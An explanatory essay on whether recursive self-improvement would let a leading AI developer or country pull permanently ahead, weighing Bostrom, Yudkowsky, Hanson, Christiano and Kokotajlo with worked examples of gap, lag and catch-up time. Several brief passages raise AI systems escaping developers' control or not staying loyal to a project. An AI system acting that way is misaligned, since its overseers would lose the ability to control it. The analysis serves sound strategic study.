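# Would recursive self-improvement put an AI leader beyond catching?

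## What the question asks and how a lead is measured

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. A developer or country slightly ahead of its rivals has slightly better systems to work on the next generation. If that advantage compounds, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival could close it. Researchers disagree about whether this would happen, partly because they disagree about facts, such as how fast rivals copy the leader, and partly because people use the word "lead" for several different quantities.

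### From Good's machine to the present term

The idea goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. Good wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham (2026) begins his survey of the vocabulary, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, with this passage. Good welcomed the prospect, and wrote in his first sentence that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early.

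Good's syllogism leaves the pace open. Each round of design might take a week or a decade, and each machine might be much better than the last or barely better. The syllogism also covers only a single series of machines, with no rival builder a year behind. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, took up the question of pace in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which examines how fast a system's intelligence would grow if it used its gains to produce further gains.

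The phrase "intelligence explosion" now has a more modest meaning than Good gave it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it for an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. In their account, as AI systems become better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds still better systems, and the cycle repeats. They concentrate on software because a developer can put an improved model back to work almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. This loop does not have to produce an explosion. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, the loop may run for years and yield less each time.

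"Recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed how the term is used in a note on the paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Everyone agrees that it refers to feedback from what models can do to how fast models improve. Some writers apply it to any such feedback, others only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and others only to research done without humans. The term caused so much confusion that METR's researchers stopped using it as a technical term.

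Two leading developers define recursive self-improvement differently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* defines it as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems, which is already under way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet." The two companies could therefore agree about the state of the technology and still seem to contradict each other. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) describe a similar problem in the research literature. They instead sort the work by human involvement, from systems with a human at each turn of the improvement loop to systems with none.

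How far a leader can pull ahead depends on whether AI does the research or only helps people do it. Help also speeds up research, but the work left to people limits how much. If AI did 90 percent of a project instantly, people would still take as long as before on the remaining tenth, so the project would run at most ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports running into it when its model Claude began writing more of the company's code and human review became the bottleneck. Assistance becomes recursion gradually, as the human share of the work shrinks. If that share falls from a tenth to a hundredth, the maximum speedup rises from ten times to a hundred.

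In late 2026 the industry is still at the assisted stage. The closest outside look is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. CNA also reports that METR judged AI not yet capable of highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

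### Companies and countries

The leader is the developer or country with the most capable AI, and the follower is its nearest rival. The answer can depend on whether one compares companies or countries. If three American developers were within weeks of one another and the best Chinese developer were several months behind them, no company would have much of a lead, but the United States would have a clear one. If the front-runner fell behind the other two, the company ranking would change but the national lead would barely move. Anthropic is comparing companies when it warns that a pause by one lab alone would change who the front-runner is and accomplish much less than a coordinated pause.

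Companies and governments that fall behind can respond in different ways. A company can raise money, hire the leader's staff and study the leader's products. A government can do all of this on a larger scale and can also pool its domestic developers, restrict exports, spy or threaten force. Chan and colleagues note that if a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one through an intelligence explosion, its rivals might have reason to take or threaten preemptive action. A company's lead becomes its country's lead only to the extent that the government uses the company's systems, which it may be unable or unwilling to do.

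Much of the formal work treats countries as the competitors. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two rival powers, has one leading and one following country and leaves races among domestic labs to companion papers. Its results therefore do not carry over directly to two companies in the same city, where staff and ideas move more freely.

### Gap, lag and catch-up time

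Gan distinguishes three measures that people conflate in ordinary speech. The capability gap is how much more capable the leader's systems are than the follower's at a given moment. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would take to match the leader if the leader stopped advancing.

Two cyclists on the same road show the difference. Both ride at 20 kilometres an hour, and one is 2 kilometres ahead. The leader passed the follower's present position six minutes ago, so the lag is six minutes. The catch-up time is also six minutes, because the follower would take that long to arrive if the leader stopped. If the road then turns downhill and each rider doubles speed on reaching the slope, they will be 4 kilometres apart once both are on it, but the follower will still be six minutes behind. If instead both stop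 for an hour's lunch while 2 kilometres apart, and the follower changes to an electric bicycle that does 40 kilometres an hour, the lag after lunch is 66 minutes, but the follower could reach the place where the leader stopped in three minutes.

| Situation | Gap | Lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ride at 20 km/h | 2 km | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Both ride downhill at 40 km/h | 4 km | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
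| After lunch, follower on the faster bicycle | 2 km | 66 minutes | 3 minutes |

The lunch stop closely resembles a case that Gan works through. His follower begins six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that halted. (Catching up takes longer than the lag because the follower progresses mostly by absorbing the leader's advances, and fewer are left to absorb as it gets closer.) Suppose both countries then honour an agreement to stop capability research for 24 months but keep installing chips. At the end, the capability gap is unchanged. The calendar lag has grown to 30 months, because the leader passed the follower's present position six months before the pause began. Catch-up time has fallen to 5.74 months, because a follower that broke the agreement would now have much more compute (the chips, data centres and power for training and running AI and for experiments).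 The inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgments rather than measurements, but the divergence between the three measures does not depend on the exact figures.

None of the three is easy to observe. Capability has no natural unit, so Gan constructs an index that runs from 0, where AI automates the engineering side of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The calendar lag is measured in months, which avoids that problem. Outsiders usually estimate it by noting when a rival's model matches a score that the leader's model reached earlier. That method compares public releases, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the systems behind the acceleration METR found were unreleased internal models, three of which finished training between July and October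 2026. The public lag is shorter than the real one if the leader holds back its best models for longer than the follower does, and longer if the follower holds back more. Catch-up time is even harder to observe, because it describes what would happen after a halt that has not occurred.

### When a lead is out of reach

"The leader pulls away" can mean at least three things: that the capability gap grows, that the calendar lag grows, or that the lead becomes permanent. People often treat an argument for one as an argument for another.

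A growing gap is the weakest claim. Suppose both sides double their score on an index every year, with the follower one year behind. When the leader is at 16, the follower is at 8, and two years later they are at 64 and 32. The gap has grown from 8 points to 32, but the lag is still one year. The gap can even widen while the lag shrinks. If the follower had cut its lag to nine months by that later date, it would be at about 38, which is 26 points behind instead of the original 8. On a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, the gap would have narrowed. Whether the gap grew therefore depends partly on the scale, which should be chosen according to what a given difference in capability allows the leader to do.

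This is also why an intelligence explosion could make a short lag matter more without lengthening it. Suppose AI progress becomes ten times as fast, and the follower accelerates in the same way six months after the leader. After the leader's first six months at the new pace, the follower is still six months behind but lacks progress that would previously have taken five years.

The lag grows only if the follower takes longer than the leader did to cover the same stretch of progress. If the leader went from one milestone to the next in three months and the follower needs five, the lag grows by two months. A faster loop at the leader does not guarantee this, because the follower may have the same loop when it reaches the same level, and it has the leader's example to copy. Something must make the follower slower over that stretch, such as less compute or less access to the leader's ideas.

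Whether a lead is permanent is a separate question. A lag that has grown for years can start to shrink if the leader reaches a limit that the follower does not yet face. A lead that would have been temporary can become permanent if the leader uses it to stop others from catching up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a position strong enough to do this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other means large enough for its holder to dominate the world. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay summarising a report from the research institute RAND, describes it as capabilities so far beyond any competitor's that the holder could keep every rival behind permanently and determine the long-run future according to its own values. Having the advantage does not guarantee that outcome, because the holder might decline to use it, or use it badly, and the chance might pass.

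RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) defines a decisive economic advantage as a regime in which asymmetries widen over time and progressively limit the follower's ability to contest the leader's position. The definition depends on how the lead is changing rather than its size at one date, so a country with a slim lead can already be in such a regime, while one with a large but shrinking lead is not. A decisive economic advantage also need not be a strategic one. RAND's model tracks income and leaves out military power, and a country whose economy is too small to catch up may still have nuclear weapons that protect it from domination.

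A lead is effectively impossible to catch when no feasible effort by the follower restores the balance within the time that matters. "Feasible" covers everything a determined rival could do with its resources, including imitation, theft, alliances and a crash programme of investment, so it is not enough to show that the follower loses if it carries on as before. "The time that matters" ends when the leader has used its lead to settle the outcome. A follower that needs three years to draw level is too late if the leader can settle the outcome in two, but not if the leader needs ten. This standard is less strict than literal impossibility, but much stricter than being behind with the gap widening.

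There are three competing positions on whether recursive self-improvement would produce a lead of that kind. The first is that it would, because better AI speeds up the work of making better AI and the leader always has the better AI. The second is that it would not, because rivals can erode early advantages by investing, imitating and redirecting their resources. The third, which RAND supports with simulations, is that either result is possible, depending on whether the feedback that widens a lead is stronger than the forces that narrow it.

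## The case that a lead would compound

The first position is that a small lead would compound. It rests on four premises: AI systems determine the pace of AI research, better systems do that research faster, the leader gets better systems first, and the leader keeps its advances to itself. If all four held, the leader would start with more capable systems than its rival and also improve them faster.

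### The four premises

Bostrom gave the first two premises their best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote the growth of a system's intelligence as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort comes from the system, the project that owns it, and the rest of the world, whose published ideas and cheaper chips the project can use. Early on, the system contributes almost nothing to its own design. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point where the system contributes more than the project and the world combined. After that, each gain in capability increases the effort going into the next one by almost as much.

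Before the crossover, a leader still depends mostly on sources of improvement outside its own AI, and its rivals share some of them. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a session of her online reading group on the book, pointed out that the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast during that period. By METR's figures, Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times what it was, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. This implies that the added AI help makes up about 38 percent of the present pace, so Anthropic has not reached the crossover unless AI already supplied about a quarter of the earlier pace.

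How quickly a system can improve itself depends on recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how hard further improvement is. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system does all the work, its capability grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, each doubling takes less time than the last. In one such case Bostrom describes, a system doubles in capability every 18 months until it reaches the crossover, the point after which it contributes most of the work of improving itself. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system is a thousand times as capable within 18 months. He offers this as an illustration and says that many other paths are possible. Grace set out his argument for a fast transition step by step in *Superintelligence 6* and wrote that she did not think it held.

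Yudkowsky looked for evidence in human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence apparently did not become drastically harder to find. Humans have also never been able to use the gains from an invention to make their brains larger or faster, as an AI system could. Yudkowsky calls the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified" and accepts that what is hard for natural selection may be easy for engineers. The reverse could also be true, so the fossil record is weak evidence about machine learning. Direct estimates of r, the returns to research effort, would be better evidence; r is above 1 if fully automated research speeds up.

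The third premise is almost true by definition, since the leader is whoever has the most capable AI. But the premise holds only if the AI is more capable at research and the leader uses its best systems for research. A developer that uses most of its compute to serve customers could have a better model than its rival and still get less research from it.

The fourth premise determines who benefits from the compounding. Yudkowsky asks why, if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the most advanced country has not left all the others far behind, and he answers that knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia's at about 3 percent, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. The ancestors of humans, by contrast, moved further and further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements, which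 may also have built on one another, never entered the chimpanzee gene pool.

AI projects would resemble the hominids if they were few and secretive, and if their systems differed so much that an improvement to one was useless to another. Yudkowsky argued that developers would have a reason for secrecy if a discovery was powerful enough, and quick enough to exploit, that they would gain more by using it than by selling it, even for a billion dollars. He leaned towards expecting a single runaway project, mainly because he expected very large returns on reinvested intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that AI systems would become similar enough to trade improvements. Yudkowsky conceded that this argument and the faster progress of open-source chess programs had moved him somewhat towards the opposite view.

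Bostrom adds that imitation may become harder as the gap grows, because a follower too far behind may be unable to absorb what the leader is doing. The leader may have moved to a technical platform that the follower's systems cannot use, and it may have become better at stopping leaks or sabotaging competitors. Replacing human researchers with AI would also remove the disgruntled employees whom rivals now hire or bribe. That advantage depends on the AI systems being loyal to the project. It would also do little to prevent theft of the model, and a single stolen copy could give the thief the leader's whole research workforce.

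### Who holds the view

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps and calls the view that a lead would compound the dominance doctrine. In the paper's summary of this view, once AI does most or all of the research, the pace of progress depends only on how good the best systems are at research, and any gap between the leader and the others "could only grow over time". The leader then turns its AI lead into military superiority and neutralises its opponents. This view assumes developers can control such systems. People in the second camp, the extinction doctrine, expect equally fast progress but think nobody would stay in control. Those in the third, the replacement doctrine, expect AI to take over much human work without giving anyone the power to dominate the rest.

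Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, made the argument about countries in a January 2025 essay on the Chinese developer DeepSeek and export controls. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes the central passage. If export controls kept China from obtaining millions of chips, Amodei wrote, only the United States and its allies would have the most capable models, at least for a time. Because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Amodei called this a possibility and said it was unclear whether such a world would last.

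Anthropic was less cautious in a pitch deck that TechCrunch reported and Amadori and colleagues cite. It predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A company raising money has an obvious reason to say this. As of October 2026, the later cycles have hardly begun, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

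Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, wrote that superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) would give a decisive economic and military advantage. Amadori and colleagues quote him as finding it plausible that a lead of mere months could be decisive, because those months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. His argument does not require the lead, measured in months, to grow.

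The doctrine as summarised is bolder than the passages cited for it from Amodei and Aschenbrenner, because "could only grow" is much stronger than "possibility" or "plausible".

### Bostrom's comparison of takeoff and lag

To judge whether one project would get far ahead, Bostrom compares the usual lag between rivals with the length of the takeoff, his term for the transition from human-level to strongly superhuman AI. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second has started. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and none will be overwhelmingly ahead at any point. For lengths in between, either outcome is possible.

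Bostrom looked at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union to estimate the usual lag. His figures are the time between the first country's success and the second's, and he describes them as very approximate.

| Technology | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 4 |
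| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 |

In all six cases, a takeoff of two weeks would have ended before the second country succeeded. A takeoff of one year would have ended before then in three of the cases, and a takeoff of ten years in none. Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects. Lags were far longer in earlier times. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, and Europeans learned to make porcelain only in the eighteenth century, over a thousand years after the Chinese.

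Six cases are a small sample, and all six were large engineering programmes that needed factories, test sites and rockets. Bostrom thinks mathematical inventions may be closer to AI because they need no new physical infrastructure, and researchers often publish such inventions. The second country in his races often had help from spies and public information, and knowing that something could be done encouraged others to try. The historical lags therefore already reflect a good deal of diffusion, the spread of the leader's advances to others. A leader that kept its secrets better than the American bomb programme could expect a longer lag.

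The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Grace's session, agreed that very fast changes in capability would give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if most of the world did not expect them. A company could go from 0.01 percent of the world's resources to 90 percent if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity. If others saw the change coming, they would presumably have bought into it earlier. Without rapid change, Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Surprise is less likely now than in 2014, since OpenAI and Anthropic both write publicly about recursive self-improvement.

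Bostrom's comparison shows whether two takeoffs overlap, but not that the follower stays behind afterwards. If a takeoff lasts two months and the follower is six months behind, the leader finishes four months before the follower begins. The follower can then go through its own takeoff, unless the leader has used those four months to prevent it.

### Whether the gap must grow

To see what compounding alone implies, suppose the leader's capability after t months is 1/(1 − t/24). The first doubling takes 12 months, the second six and the third three. This is very strong recursive self-improvement, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The formula gives infinite capability at month 24, so it must stop applying before then.

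Now suppose a follower travels the same path six months later. At month 0 the leader is at 1 and the follower at 0.8, a ratio of 1.25. At month 18 they are at 4 and 2, a ratio of 2. At month 23 they are at 24 and about 3.4, a ratio of 7. The ratio between their capabilities has grown, even though the follower is still exactly six months behind.

The lag stays fixed because both developers go through the stages of the same loop at the same speed. The table adds a follower that is 20 percent slower and one that is 20 percent faster. Each cell gives the capability ratio and then the calendar lag.

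| Follower's speed along the leader's path | Month 0 | Month 18 | Month 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1.25 times, 6 months | 2 times, 6 months | 7 times, 6 months |
| 20 percent slower | 1.25 times, 6 months | 2.6 times, 9.6 months | 11.6 times, 10.6 months |
| 20 percent faster | 1.25 times, 6 months | 1.4 times, 2.4 months | 2.4 times, 1.4 months |

The faster follower cuts its lag from six months to six weeks, but the leader's advantage in capability still almost doubles. An observer who saw only the ratio of their capabilities would conclude that the leader was pulling away, even though the follower had almost caught up.

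Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays constant. If capability doubles every year, a leader one year ahead is always twice as capable as its follower. Amadori and colleagues describe the dominance doctrine as expecting progress to compound exponentially and the gap to grow at an ever-increasing pace. The absolute difference in capability does grow this way, but the ratio does so only if growth is faster than exponential. Compounding alone does not increase the time by which the follower lags under either kind of growth.

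A ceiling on capability would limit the advantage further. Suppose neither developer can exceed a capability of 24. The leader reaches that limit at month 23 and the follower at month 29. The leader's advantage peaks at 7 times the follower's capability, and six months later the two are equal. The leader is more than twice as capable for only ten months, from month 18 to month 28, so it has to use that advantage within that period.

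Recursive self-improvement is therefore not enough to make a lead permanent. The follower must also move more slowly through the same stages of progress, or the leader must be able to decide the outcome while it is far ahead.

### Kokotajlo's argument from fast progress

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works at the AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a brief lead could be enough to give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He assumed a scenario less extreme than Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's, in which many projects take part and progress resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times as fast. He put the chance that a single project could still gain a decisive advantage in this scenario at 30 percent or more.

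Kokotajlo argued from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete a decade or so later. He inferred that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world. If progress were 10 times as fast, the equivalent lead would be 3 years, and at 100 times it would be about four months. More recent writers expect speeds in this range. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes AI driving a century of technological progress in a few years. If that took four years, progress would be 25 times as fast, and 30 years' worth would take a little over 14 months.

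Kokotajlo thought leads of this length were common enough in technology and that a determined project could keep one. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own atomic bomb. Britain failed to keep its industrial techniques at home, but he argued that a whole economy leaks far more than one company does. He also expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly as research accelerated, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same.

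One of his illustrations contains an arithmetic error. He imagines a one-year lead shrinking to six months and says that six months would be worth 15 to 150 years at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times that pace, six months would be worth 5 to 50 years. That reaches his 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

Kokotajlo himself later found a more serious error. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused two measures of a lead, the number of ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks, and the time the follower needs to catch up. In his model, projects discover ideas and either publish or hoard them, and a project with access to more ideas makes faster progress. A project that hoards therefore has a growing stock of private ideas. Kokotajlo had taken this to mean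 that its lead in time would also hold or grow.

An example with invented numbers shows the mistake. Suppose a follower gains 100 ideas a year and lacks 300 that the leader has hoarded, so it is three years behind. If all research then becomes ten times as fast, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year and could make up the 300 in less than four months. To remain three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 hoarded ideas. Kokotajlo's decisive lead of 30 years at the old pace is also 3,000 ideas, so the leader still has to make its hoard ten times as large to reach it, just as it did before the acceleration.

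Whether the leader keeps its lead in time as research accelerates depends on where its ideas come from. If every project uses only its own discoveries, the leader's stock of private ideas grows in step with the pace of research, and its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that stay three seconds apart as they accelerate up a ramp onto a motorway. His original conclusion would still hold in that case, because the lead needed to be decisive has become shorter while the actual lead has not. But if only 10 percent of the leader's new ideas are its own and the other 90 percent are public, most of the acceleration helps its rivals too. The leader's advantage in ideas then grows slightly, while its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

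Kokotajlo concluded that leads shorten automatically as general progress speeds up, unless the leading project accounts for a large part of that progress. In a reply below the review, he said the corrected argument led to "something close to the opposite conclusion" for a widely distributed takeoff. He still thought a corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. He also still expected spying to speed up less than research, but was no longer sure that this would outweigh the automatic shortening.

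His review lists other things that might lengthen a lead. The front-runner attracts talent and investment more easily, a product with more users may yield more data, and large companies often lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Unlike the loop itself, these factors could make the follower take longer to achieve the same progress. But a company that keeps its innovations off the market gives up income and may lose to one that sells them.

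He also notes that Christiano accepted a version of the argument for countries. Christiano thought that a major power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that smaller entities such as companies could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight a government if it could gain control of one through lobbying and political activism.

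### When a rival gives up

A lead can also last because the follower stops trying. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), the economists Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole studied when firms racing for a patent will keep competing and when a tiny head start will end the contest.

Suppose a patent is worth 100 to the firm that gets it and nothing to the other. Research costs each firm 8 a month. The leader needs ten more months and the follower eleven, and neither can work faster. Either firm would profit alone, since the leader would spend 80 and the follower 88. If both continue, the leader wins after ten months and the follower loses 80. The follower foresees this and leaves at once. A head start of one day would have the same effect, because the follower could still never get in front. Fudenberg and his co-authors call this ε-preemption,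 after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

The result changes if the follower can leapfrog the leader and become the favourite. It might do so by working harder for a while before the leader notices, or by making a lucky discovery partway through a project with several stages. Being behind then no longer means certain defeat, and both firms may keep spending.

AI development fits the first case poorly. The developer of the second-best model can still sell it, whereas the runner-up for a patent gets nothing. A government that fears domination by a rival has reasons to continue regardless of profit. AI research also has many stages, and a new method could put a follower in front. Secrecy also makes this result harder to combine with the compounding argument. A follower gives up because it can see that it is losing, so a leader that hides its advances also hides the evidence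 that would discourage its rival.

Investors may be easier to discourage than governments. If investors came to believe that nobody could catch the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026, they would stop funding those companies' rivals. The rivals would then fall behind for lack of money, even if recursive self-improvement alone would have been too weak to keep them behind.

### The conditions required

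For recursive self-improvement to put a leader beyond catching, the following would have to hold:

1. AI systems do enough of the research to determine how fast the leader progresses, so that neither human work nor experiments hold it back.
2. Better systems speed up research enough, and for long enough, to carry the leader far ahead before it meets a limit.
3. The leader uses its best systems for research and can pay for this without selling its advances in a form that others can copy.
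4. A large share of the leader's progress comes from its own discoveries, and these do not reach the follower through publication, hiring, imitation or theft.
5. The follower takes longer than the leader did to cover the same ground, or the existing lag is already longer than the leader needs to settle the outcome.
6. The leader stays in control of its systems and can use its advantage to stop the follower from completing the same path later.

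If a follower would drop out of the race, the fifth and sixth conditions become easier to meet, because a rival that is no longer investing does not have to be slowed or stopped.

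## The case that followers would keep up

The second position is that followers would keep up because they can run the same improvement loop as the leader once their systems are good enough. They can also copy the leader's discoveries, which usually takes fewer resources than making them. A follower can skip the experiments that failed, hire people who know which experiments worked, and perhaps use the leader's models as researchers. If all this is easy enough, recursive self-improvement would speed up the whole field and no developer would stay far ahead.

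### Many small innovations

Hanson argued for this position against Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the posts along with a transcript of a debate they held in person in 2011. ("Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement.)

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that chooses a set of tools useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and uses each new version to build the next. It stays closed until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson pointed out that tools have always helped improve other tools. Bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and by his count no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. An investor would need a good reason to expect UberTool to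 start another.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that his team use computers to build better computer tools, and then use those to build better ones still. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have made much difference, even if Engelbart had travelled forward in time to see modern software. To be effective, most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

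Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because his tools did little to help him design better ones. A better mouse barely improves the mind of the person designing the next mouse, whereas an AI system that improves its own design becomes a better designer. The Engelbart case is therefore evidence against fast self-improvement only to the extent that AI resembles earlier tools.

Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor in any industry gets ahead. Leads are larger when rivals have unequal resources, when winning once makes it easier to win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They are smaller when firms need one another's products, when information leaks, and when shared standards make leaked information easier to use.

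Luck is less likely to put one team far ahead when progress comes from many small ideas than when it comes from a few large ones. Suppose two equally good teams each try four ideas, and each idea has an even chance of working. A team will average two successes, with a standard deviation of one, so luck could easily give one team three successes and the other only one. If each team instead tries 400 smaller ideas, the average is 200 and the standard deviation is 10, which is 5 percent of the average rather than 50 percent. A team with twice the resources could still try twice as many ideas. The calculation assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently, which would not be true if early successes made a team better at finding later ones.

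In the 2011 debate, Hanson compared the three great accelerations of the past. The first humans displaced nearly all their competitors. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over land, and half from their neighbours copying them. Industry gave northern Europe a large advantage, but Edinburgh, which Hanson treated as the birthplace of the Industrial Revolution, did not take over the world. He thought the first mover's advantage had shrunk mainly because information leaked more easily. Three cases are weak evidence of a trend, and Yudkowsky thought the next transition would look more like the rise of human intelligence than like the Industrial Revolution.

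They also disagreed about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky guessed that AI needed about ten more major insights into how intelligence works. Hanson thought most of a mind's power comes from the facts, routines and strategies it has accumulated. He compared it to a city: somebody could build a better-planned New York in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's strength is the people already in it and what they do. On this view, a brilliant new design in one laboratory would start far behind the rest of the world.

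Today's language models support Hanson on this point, since they learn mostly from text people have written, and rivals can collect much of the same text. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also described GPT-4 as the product of many small improvements on GPT-3. But the transformer, the design nearly all these models use, is a fairly simple idea, and much of the later progress came from training with more compute. Rivals have unequal amounts of compute, and Hanson himself lists unequal resources as a cause of larger leads.

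Hanson was arguing against one scenario, in which a small team in a basement outgrows the entire world. He called this unlikely, though worth some people's attention. A large AI company starts from a different position, with thousands of staff and a good share of the world's best chips. To stay ahead, it only has to outpace its closest competitor, which is much easier than outgrowing the whole world.

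### Rivals with nearly equal systems

Christiano made a version of the argument that does not depend on the leader being small. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes him as taking up Hanson's gradualist side, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He set out his reasons in the 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", which he and Yudkowsky later went through passage by passage in an online conversation (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

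Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be extraordinary, since output growing at 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double. "Slow" here means that weaker AI systems would transform the economy before the most powerful ones arrived.

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that would produce almost as much economic growth and military power. He applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. Before an AI can improve itself very quickly, a weaker AI will be improving itself more slowly, so self-improvement will not start suddenly in one place.

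Followers can keep up only if they have slightly worse AI by the time the leader has the better one. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on the debate, reconstructs why Christiano expects no single winner in that case. The runners-up can defend themselves with systems almost as capable as the leader's, and they soon reach the level the leader had, though by then the leader has advanced further. A leader that wanted to be cautious with its AI would also be in a weak position, because rivals using theirs without restraint could match it.

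A leader four months ahead is 1.26 times as capable as the runners-up if capability doubles every year, but 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. Runners-up therefore stay "almost as capable" only if the lag shrinks roughly in proportion to the doubling time, which gradual progress does not guarantee.

Yudkowsky objected mainly to Christiano's second step, arguing that a system with 95 percent of the technology need not have 95 percent of the effect, or even 10 percent. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as humans but have never developed industrial technology. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it could almost do so, but it was useless as a source of power. If AI research has a threshold of this kind, a follower just below it could have nearly the same system as the leader but get much less from it.

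Christiano had already answered the chimpanzee comparison. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science, so their uselessness at it is weak evidence about the value of a slightly weaker AI that people have deliberately made useful. Yudkowsky replied that a small evolutionary change nevertheless opened up many abilities at once, and that AI developers might find a similar change. *Soft-hard takeoff* considers a combination of the two views, in which progress is gradual until AI is somewhat below human level and then jumps.

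The evidence so far favours Christiano's view of the early stages. The AI systems that METR studied at Anthropic were speeding up research well before they could do it alone, as he would expect. There could still be a threshold later, when human work stops being the bottleneck.

### Using the leader's model to build the next one

The economist Parker Whitfill has pointed out a more direct way to follow. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8, then sells access to GPT-8. A follower can buy access and use GPT-8 to build GPT-9. If the follower finishes GPT-9 before OpenAI does, it takes the lead, and it has spent far less on research because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

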